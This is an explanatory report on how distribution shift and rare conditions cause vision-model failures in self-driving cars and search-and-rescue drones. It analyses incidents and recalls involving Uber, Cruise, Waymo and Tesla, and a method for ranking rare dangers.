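# Distribution shift and rare dangers in autonomous driving and automated rescue

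## Why vision models fail on situations they have not seen

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It relies on vision models, which are programs, almost always neural networks, that identify and locate objects in camera images. Rescue drones that search forests and floodplains for missing people rely on similar models. These models learn to distinguish a person from a tree trunk by training on images that people have labeled, rather than by following rules that engineers wrote. They generally work well on images that resemble the ones they were trained on.

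The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in a model's training data. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the situations that occur when the model is in use, and an out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training data. Both matter for safety because people collect most training images in ordinary conditions, while crashes and searches happen disproportionately in unusual ones.

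### How a vision model learns

Training begins with pairs of an image x and a label y. For a detector, the label consists of a box around each person, car or sign, with its name. The model f turns an image into an output by way of millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. A loss function L measures how far the output lies from the label, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. After many passes through the collection the average loss over its N examples is low. This average is the empirical risk:

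(1/N) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The builder of a car or a drone cares about the true risk, which is the average loss over everything the model will meet in use. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it over the true distribution of inputs and labels. Nobody knows that distribution, so training has to use the average loss on the training images instead. This is a good substitute as long as the images in use come from the same distribution as the training images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this condition the closed-world assumption and note that developers often make it for systems that will work in an open world.

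If no training image shows a flooded road, the training loss does not measure how a model responds to one. Two models can then have the same training loss but give opposite outputs on a flooded road, and which one the builder gets depends on the network's structure and on accidents of training such as its random starting values. A situation that appears once in a million images poses nearly the same problem, because failing on it completely barely changes the average loss. Testing on images held back from the same collection will not reveal the problem, because the same situations are missing or rare in those images.

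Training on ordinary images does nothing to make a classifier report low confidence on images far from its training data. A classifier computes a raw score for each category and usually converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the confidences add up to 1. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) states that every classifier should give nearly equal confidence to all categories when an input is far from the training data.

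Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common type of network becomes highly confident on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network consists of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that moves away from the training data in a fixed direction eventually enters a region that extends forever. There the scores change in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each category, so the gap between the highest score and the rest grows without limit. If two categories score 2 and 1, softmax gives the first a confidence of 0.73. Ten times further out, ignoring constant terms, the scores are 20 and 10 and the confidence is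 0.99995. Dividing all scores by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only makes the effect appear further from the training data.

Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because the proof needs an unbounded space and pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. A flooded road is an unusual arrangement of ordinary pixel values, and the theorem does not determine what a given network will do with it. The theorem does show that standard networks have no built-in tendency to become less sure as inputs become stranger. The paper also shows that radial basis function networks, which score inputs by their distance from stored examples, do approach equal confidence in every class as inputs move away from those examples. The defect therefore comes from how a model is designed and trained, and is not inherent to classification.

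A detector scores each candidate patch of an image for "person" and usually outputs nothing when the score is low. The score may be low because the patch shows bare rock, or because it shows a person in a posture and light that the training images lacked, and the score alone does not indicate which.

### Covariate and semantic shift

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs X, written P(X), changes between training and use, while the correct label Y for any given input, described by P(Y|X), stays the same. The standard example is a pedestrian in fog, which changes the pixels but not the correct label, "pedestrian". Hodge and colleagues list causes including a blurred or vibrating camera, heavier rain than the designers anticipated, and the import of a car built for American roads into Britain. The model can still fail when the correct labels stay the same, because it learned to approximate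 them only for the kinds of input in its training examples.

Semantic shift concerns the labels. Usually, the model encounters a kind of object it has no category for. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the kangaroo as an example of an object missing from urban driving data. A detector whose only categories are car, cyclist and pedestrian cannot classify a kangaroo correctly, so it either assigns the animal to one of the three or treats it as background. Hodge and colleagues also use the term for a change in what an existing label means.

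Fog alters the whole image, whereas a kangaroo occupies a patch of an otherwise familiar scene. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) base their definitions on this difference in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*. They define a corner case as an observation whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so fog is no longer a corner case once the training data includes it. They criticize the older practice of listing scenarios that people find difficult. One such list classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had systems on the road that operated only in traffic jams.

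### What counts as an edge case

Engineers more often say "edge case", and companies sometimes use the phrase to suggest that an incident was too odd to matter. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to that use in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He explains edge cases by picturing each item of training data as a dot on a chart. Drives on dry days form one cluster and drives on wet days another, and the system is presumed to properly handle any new situation that falls inside a cluster.

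A road still damp after rain lies between the clusters of dry and wet roads in the training data. Without examples of damp roads, the model may treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response could be in between. A rescue drone's detector could have a similar gap if it learned from photographs taken straight down from high altitude and slanted views taken near the ground, but the drone flies at a height halfway between.

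A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both clusters, so the training data gives no basis for extrapolation. Robotaxis in service have encountered flooded roads and closed construction lanes. A rescue drone faces the same problem when it flies at night with a detector trained only on daylight images. This is likely to happen, because missions begin after floods, during wildfires, in storms or at night, while *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) points out that the two standard image collections for drone search come from calm, clear, well-lit days.

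Other situations, called tail events, are part of normal operation but so rare that the data lacks them. For example, dry pavement is occasionally slippery because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares the problem to learning about a lottery from a million tickets. The odds of a jackpot are about 1 in 292 million, so the sample will almost certainly not contain one, even though it is the most important outcome. For rescue, *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory* (Cooper, Frost and Robe, 2003) mentions lost children who hide from searchers because adults have taught them to avoid strangers. A distribution has a heavy tail when very many kinds of event are each this rare but together common enough to matter.

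In the hardest cases, every object in the image is familiar. Any good driving dataset includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the person cross and go on. But if a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The car must therefore recognize whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and the clues to that (a bright vest, a visible work zone) may be missing or out of view. Similarly, in a search, a rucksack and a slope are both familiar, but a rucksack on an empty slope suggests that someone has passed. *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) found that standard datasets often leave out such belongings, or deliberately include them as things a detector should ignore.

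Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents or omits, whether or not people find it rare. Winter parkas are an edge case for a system trained only on summer data. His team tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. By this definition, missing people are an edge case in wilderness search. Manzini and Murphy observe that people in the standard images often wear clean, bright clothes, stand in the open or on trails, and even hold drone controllers. Real missing people are often muddy, and they tend to seek shelter and move to lower ground.

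Koopman goes further and defines every mistake an automated vehicle makes, except those caused by equipment defects, as an edge case, which is too broad to help with diagnosis. Hodge and colleagues distinguish three situations, using the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is approved to operate. A rare European sign is inside that domain, but the model may fail to learn it because only a few training images show it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because of how the developers tuned the training. More images would help with the rare sign but might not fix a fault in the training procedure.

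### From camera to action

A detection error becomes dangerous when the rest of the system acts on it. Hodge and colleagues divide an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a car, cameras and other sensors record the scene. Perception models turn the recording into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction component estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planner chooses a path that avoids those places. Controllers then follow the path using the steering, brakes and motor.

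Each stage depends on the output of the one before it. If the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the prediction component cannot estimate that person's path, and the planner may route the car through the space where the person is standing, even though both components are working correctly. Wrong categories cause harm less directly. If the detector labels a road worker as a pedestrian, the prediction component may wrongly forecast that the worker will cross the road. Other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can catch some of these errors if their own data is clear enough.

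An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with a single network that maps sensor data to a path or to driving commands. It learns largely from recordings of driving. An object without a category can still influence the output, because the network does not have to assign objects to a fixed list of categories. But engineers can no longer check that list when looking for the source of an error, and the network still depends on what the recordings contain. Koopman suspects that bad behaviour is harder to train out of end-to-end systems, but labels this as speculation. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he also allows that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, may handle more of the heavy tail of rare situations. However, based on expert judgment rather than measurement, he does not expect them to be safe enough by themselves soon.

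### Recall, precision and the confidence threshold

Every detector needs a confidence threshold, the score above which its output counts as a detection. Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and each incorrect one is a false alarm. Suppose a drone takes 1,000 photographs in which 20 people are visible:

| Light and threshold | Detections | Correct | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
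|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 80% | 40% |
| Daylight, 0.8 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Dusk, 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 100% |

Raising the threshold in daylight removes most of the false alarms, but the detector then misses six people it found before. At dusk, it gives real people lower scores and finds only four of the 20 at the old threshold. Its precision is now perfect, so an operator who judged the system by the quality of its alerts would think it had improved.

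Precision also depends on how many people there are to find. In images of a forest with nobody in it, every detection is false and precision is zero, no matter how good the detector is. Studies of search therefore often count false alarms per image. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) did this on 4,400 images without people and concluded that detectors with similar overall accuracy can produce very different numbers of false alarms. A threshold that works in one place may not work in another. In *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) set a threshold to meet a false-alarm target at one location, but a standard detector exceeded that target by 1.7 to 3.4 times at new locations.

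A detector that scores well on a benchmark may still perform poorly in a real search. In 2023 Manzini and Murphy applied a detector to 18,759 images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker missing in Japan. The detector had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 84.0% on a standard test set. It flagged 1,377 of the search images, often because of rocks, bushes and branches, and routinely missed members of the search team who were in plain view. The researchers checked the output of this model and an earlier version by hand and passed four images to the search teams, but Wu-Murad was still missing when they published.

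### What a mistake costs on the road and in a search

Automated rescue includes drones that look for people, models that map damaged buildings and blocked roads from aerial or satellite images after a disaster, and machines that assess casualties, for instance by estimating from video whether someone is breathing. In most of this work, a person reads the output before anyone acts on it. A self-driving car has no time for this, because it may have only a second or two to brake. A false alarm can also be dangerous, since braking hard for a shadow risks a collision from behind.

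In a search, a false alarm takes up an operator's attention or sends a team to the wrong place. A miss does more harm, and the harm comes later. *Lost Person Behavior*, Robert Koester's handbook for search planners, says that to find someone, a team has to search the area where the person is and detect the person there. Planners estimate a probability for each. *Sweep Width Estimation for Ground Search and Rescue* (Koester, Cooper and colleagues, 2004) explains that planners use the result of an unsuccessful search to plan the next one, so it is essential to estimate how likely the searchers were to detect someone.

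Suppose planners give a 60% chance that a missing hiker is in the western valley and a 40% chance that the hiker is in the eastern one. A drone searches the west and its detector reports nothing. If the detector finds 80% of people in such terrain, as it does in daylight, the chance that the hiker is in the west falls to (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4), or 23%, and the teams rightly go east. But if the drone flew at dusk and the detector finds only 10% of people in that light, the chance is still 57%. Planners who relied on the daylight figure would then send the teams east when the hiker is more likely to be in the west. The drone's output would not alert them to the mistake because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani stress, an empty frame looks the same as one in which the detector has missed someone.

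Human searchers also miss people, and how often they do depends on conditions. Koester and colleagues placed adult-sized dummies along search routes and calculated an effective sweep width, a measure of how detectable an object is in given surroundings. It ranged from 142 metres for a brightly coloured dummy in a Virginia forest in winter to 17 metres for a drab one in dense forest in Washington State. Planners can use such figures to estimate how much an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that the missing person is in the area. The equivalent for a drone's detector is recall measured in the light, weather and terrain of the actual flight.

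## What robotaxi failures show about missed and mishandled dangers

A driverless car may enter floodwater because its vision model missed the water, or because the model detected the water but the planner gave it too little weight. The outcome alone does not show which fault occurred. Training the vision model on more images of flooded roads can help with the first fault but not the second.

An engineer can therefore read an incident record in the order the system works: whether it detected the danger, whether it chose a suitable response, whether anyone contacted for help answered correctly, and whether the company's correction stopped the same thing from happening again. One crash can involve failures at several of these steps.

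In the United States, most public records of such incidents come from two federal bodies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, investigates suspected defects and oversees recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. A robotaxi recall is a formal declaration of a safety defect, and the remedy is usually new software or a new limit on where the cars may drive. The company writes the recall filing itself, so the filing can describe inner workings of the software that outsiders cannot see, but it does not include the sensor recordings needed to check the account.

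Most of the recent filings concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, but that does not show that its cars are worse than others. When NHTSA began investigating Waymo's conduct around school buses in October 2025, the company's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about twice a week. A test fleet driving 10,000 miles a week would meet it about once in two years. NHTSA used similar reasoning when it concluded from a single reported incident that earlier ones of the same kind were likely.

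### The pedestrian Uber's software never identified

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then changed its classification of her several times, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

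The changes of category also made it harder to predict where the pedestrian was going, because Uber's software stopped using an object's past positions each time it assigned a new category. The software did not determine that she was in the car's path and that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It did not brake at once, because Uber had built in a one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. The company relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

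The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The sensors registered the pedestrian early, so a failure to see her does not explain the crash. More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the system's classification of her more consistent, but they would not have changed how it handled her past positions, the braking delay or the reliance on a single inattentive operator.

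### Floodwater the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that because of a defect, its cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect a potentially impassable flooded lane.

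A flooded road is a standard example of an out-of-distribution input, but perception worked well enough here to detect the danger, and the failure came afterwards. Waymo left the form's entry for the cause blank, and at least two explanations fit what it did report. The planner may have treated a collision from behind on a fast road as a greater risk than the water. Or the estimate of the water may have been too imprecise to justify stopping, because depth is hard to judge from a distance.

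If the planner gives too little weight to a danger, better perception would not be enough. Suppose that entering impassable water is 50 times as bad as stopping for water that turns out to be shallow. The car should then stop whenever the chance that the water is impassable exceeds about 2%. A planner that slows the car but doesn't stop it at a 20% chance is making a mistake, even if the estimate is accurate. If the car instead misjudges the depth, the weighting may be sound, and engineers would need to improve the depth estimate.

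Waymo's immediate correction addressed neither. On the day of the incident, it narrowed the operational design domain of all 3,791 affected cars, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times where faster roads were more likely to flood. Such a restriction can quickly protect passengers while engineers look for a better solution, but it depends on predicting where water will be. If a water main burst on a dry day, a car could still encounter a flooded lane and would respond to the water as it did before. Waymo wrote in May that it was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA, in its letter acknowledging the recall, required an amended report describing it.

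### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway cases began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove into planned construction zones once on April 11, 2026 and five times on April 19. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars drove past the ramp-closure signs because they did not recognize them. An internal safety committee began reviewing the events on April 20 and restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures.

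On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes these entries to one or both of two faults. The system failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A car with the second fault might detect every cone and still enter the closed lane to avoid another hazard. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars had each fault, so it is unclear how much improving recognition alone would have helped.

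Waymo restricted freeway driving again and, on June 8, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separate operational changes allowed more remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the car. The company began installing the software on June 16, began resuming freeway driving on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

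In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman argues that a company that put safety first would have started investigating the problem on April 11, without waiting for the five further events a week later. He adds that Waymo does not say whether it did. His larger objection is that Waymo repeatedly tries a quick fix and issues a recall only after more incidents. The two earlier cases he cites involved floods and school buses.

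The Phoenix and Bay Area events give this criticism some support. In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for closures that road authorities had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, possibly in part because of how their planning software ranked hazards. A fix for missed closures would not necessarily stop cars from driving between cones. Still, thirteen events in little more than five weeks should have suggested a broader weakness.

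The June remedy was broader, but Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to the next recall filing (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes coned off for construction.

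California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways in the state starting November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents the department cited. One was the three cars' entry, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

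The department acted despite Waymo's corrective measures because the company's cars kept entering places where people were working. Waymo must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to California's freeways. The company replied that it was working with the state and that the Highway 101 entries had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets but planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

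On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Wilkins quotes a Waymo spokesperson who called the recalls "standard steps" in refining the technology as the company expands into more complex driving.

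It is hard to say how much the June remedy achieved. Waymo's filings list 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and Rivers's figures give 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The counts are close, but comparing rates would require the freeway mileage in each period. Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring and its fleet grew over the summer, so the remedy may have lowered the rate, though not enough to keep cars away from road crews. The reports also don't show whether the cars in the autumn failed to recognize the closures or recognized them and responded wrongly. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the June software failed at its intended task or had never covered the circumstances the cars met in the autumn.

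### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. A Waymo robotaxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus in 2025, and NHTSA opened an investigation that October. Waymo then traced a series of these incidents to a change in its software.

According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a stopped bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. In the first event Waymo later linked to the fault, on September 22, a car slowed to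 5 mph and then proceeded while the bus's stop arm was still out.

Here the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. But it made a wrong prediction about the bus, and a rule let courtesy to other traffic override the duty to wait. A test of bus recognition alone might not have revealed these errors. The features for giving way were older than the August release, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only with that release, so the fault was not a long-standing gap in the training data. An update to one component can create a new danger in a situation that the system previously handled acceptably.

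Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, 2025, and in December announced a recall of 3,067 vehicles. It had linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient and declined Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts.

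That request came out of a dispute with the Austin school district. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes a letter in which the district listed 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. NHTSA emailed Waymo on November 24 to ask about the letter and the state of the fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*), so the letter must have been written no later than three weeks after the November rollout began. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the new software, so these passes are weak evidence that the fix itself failed.

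An incident two months later gives clearer evidence of a different weakness. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, in clear weather and daylight. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), draws on video evidence. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

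The car stopped correctly and asked the right question, but the agent's wrong answer led it to pass the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, so the misjudgment was not unique to automation. But the case shows that passing a decision to a person is a safeguard only if that person can see the scene properly and answers correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave the wrong answer. A poor view, haste and an unclear procedure would each require a different correction.

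WIRED reported in March 2026 that the district also tried to help Waymo collect training data on its buses. More images could be useful if the car asked its question because it was uncertain about the bus or its lights, since with a more reliable classifier it might not have needed to ask. Once the car asked, though, more images could not have prevented the agent's mistake. They would also have done little about the fault behind the December recall, in which the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then calculated that they should move.

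On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA counted took place after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The agency will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Both questions are necessary. In the January 12 incident, the car waited and a person gave the wrong answer. To a bus driver, that looks the same as the original software fault, but it can happen even if Waymo removed that fault completely.

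The correction could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, because the period after it was much longer. The faulty release was in broad use for about two months. Suppose that 10 incidents happened in those two months and 20 in the following nine months of school. Two thirds of all incidents would have come after the correction, although the monthly rate had fallen from 5 to about 2.2. NHTSA has not published its total, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures. The later incidents do show that robotaxis continued to pass stopped buses, whatever the cause, after Waymo had declared its fixes sufficient.

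Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based largely on NHTSA's filing. If later measures reduced the problem in the spring, a count that begins in November 2025 could hide the improvement. But citations are an incomplete measure, because a car can pass a bus illegally without receiving one, as happened in the first event Waymo identified, and schools are closed for part of the period since March. Better evidence would be the number of illegal passes per thousand encounters with stopped buses, reported separately for each software version, along with the cause of each pass.

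### Officers, buses and children out of view

In several cases, the car could not see the important person or vehicle for a time. The second of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests that the software treated the instruction as lapsed once the car lost sight of the officer, although the published accounts do not describe the mechanism. A human driver would normally assume an order to stop still holds when a truck passes in front of the officer. Waymo completed an update on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

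Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, had a related failure in March 2023, when one of its cars ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise, the car had correctly identified the bus as having two connected sections, but as the bus turned, the rear section hid the front one, and the software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front section. The rear section was slowing directly ahead of the car, which braked too late. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles and changed the software. The car kept relying on a part of the bus it could no longer see, whereas Uber's software in Tempe discarded information it still needed. Designers have to decide how long the software should trust an earlier observation, and more images of buses or pedestrians will not settle that.

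On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite lane, then crossed quickly between that car and a large Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She reported minor injuries.

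NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, gives a different early description, in which the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. Both versions place a large vehicle between the child and the oncoming car, so the system may have had very little time to detect her. The system responded in some way, since the car braked, but neither document establishes when it detected her or whether it could have braked sooner.

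NHTSA is therefore investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution before she came into view, since it was near a school during drop-off hours, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. These were all signs that a child might appear. Under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 1.4 metres from 10 mph, not counting the delay before the brakes act. If the investigation finds that the car should have been going more slowly, the failure will lie in how the system weighed familiar and visible clues, even if it detected the girl as soon as its sensors could.

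NHTSA is also examining how the car responded after the impact. This response can affect how badly someone is hurt, as it did when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023. In Santa Monica, the car stopped almost immediately. A remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the curb.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The Waymo incidents in Austin and Santa Monica happened in clear daylight, but a separate NHTSA investigation concerns covariate shift caused by poor visibility. The agency began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so a person in the driver's seat must supervise it and remains responsible for the driving.

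NHTSA set out to examine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. Sun glare on a camera may leave a vision model with too little information to find a pedestrian. If the system also doesn't detect that its cameras are impaired, it cannot warn the driver in time to take over. The driver may see more clearly than the cameras and prevent a crash anyway, but the Tempe case shows the danger of relying on a supervisor who has had little to do for a long time.

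In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that can lead it to seek a recall. The upgrade means the agency considered the evidence strong enough to continue, but it is not a finding that a defect exists. The inquiry's scope had grown from about 2.4 million vehicles to more than three million.

### The cases by the step that failed

In the table, "recognition" means a failure to detect or identify the danger, and "response" means an error in predicting, weighing or reacting to a danger the system had detected.

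| Case | Step that failed | State of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian in Tempe, 2018 | Recognition, response and human supervision | Not comparable: a test car, with no recall |
| Cruise, articulated bus, 2023 | Response: prediction from a hidden front section | Software update and recall |
| Tesla, poor visibility, from 2024 | Under investigation: recognition and warning of the driver | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
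| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Response: car moved off to avoid obstructing traffic | Update finished November 17, 2025; most incidents NHTSA counted came later |
| Waymo, school bus in Austin, January 12, 2026 | Human answer to a correct question | NTSB investigation open |
| Waymo, child in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Not established; possibly too little caution beforehand | NTSB and NHTSA investigations opened |
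| Waymo, ramp closures in Phoenix, April 2026 | Recognition | Operational measures, followed by the Bay Area entries in May |
| Waymo, flooded road, April 2026 | Response: car slowed but did not stop | Operating limits; final remedy pending when Waymo filed the recall |
| Waymo, coned lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Recognition, response or both | Update in June, followed by 11 more incidents in October and November |
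| Waymo, closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Not established | Freeway service suspended; no remedy yet |
| Waymo, officer directing traffic, 2026 | Probably response: officer temporarily out of view | Update finished November 6, 2026 |

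## Deciding which rare dangers matter and how much evidence they require

Floods, roadworks and school buses are familiar to American drivers, so a developer could have listed the dangers behind Waymo's recalls in advance. It is harder to decide which dangers to work on first and how much evidence would show that the rest, including those nobody has listed, are rare enough to accept.

### Listing and ranking dangers

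The list starts from the operational design domain, because a driverless car must handle whatever happens within that domain. A regulation on driver assistance on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, describes an automated driving system as able to manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its domain without further input from the driver. A developer can shorten the list by narrowing the domain, as Waymo did by keeping its cars off faster roads that were likely to flood.

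Engineers then look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that can make the system behave dangerously even when every part works as designed. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from the camera. Engineers find many of these conditions in crash records and driving logs, and others through local knowledge. Koopman's examples include families walking to worship on Friday evenings, road closures for foot races, and the first day of school.

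Many dangers are combinations of conditions. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of an icy road with low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, but the combination is rare. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations, so a team has to choose which to test. Other dangers appear to involve only one condition, such as a light haze that a person would find unremarkable but that makes the perception system fail.

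To rank the dangers, a team can multiply how often the system meets each one by the chance that it mishandles it and by the harm that follows. The figures below are invented:

| Danger | Miles between encounters | Chance of mishandling | Chance of a serious injury if mishandled | Serious injuries per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep floodwater | 1,000,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 20 | 10 |
| Pedestrian in sun glare | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 |
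| Closed freeway lane | 50,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| Stopped school bus | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |

Floodwater is the rarest danger here but ranks first because the system handles it so badly. The school bus ranks last, but a developer might move it up because the victims would be children and the law requires drivers to stop.

The chance of mishandling is usually the least certain of the three factors. If it were 1 in 50 for floodwater instead of 1 in 5, floodwater would drop to third place. Early testing is therefore most useful where a better estimate could change the ranking. Near misses help estimate the chance of mishandling. As Koopman argues, a potentially severe event is still a safety issue even if nobody happens to get hurt.

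The same method works for a search, with flights in place of miles. Suppose that a rescue team makes 90 flights in daylight and 10 at dusk, each over an area where someone is missing, and that its detector misses 20% of people in daylight and 80% at dusk. It will miss 18 people in daylight and eight at dusk. If a person missed at dusk spends a cold night outside and is three times as likely to die as a person missed in daylight, the misses at dusk will cause more deaths even though there are fewer of them.

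### What standards and regulations require for unknown dangers

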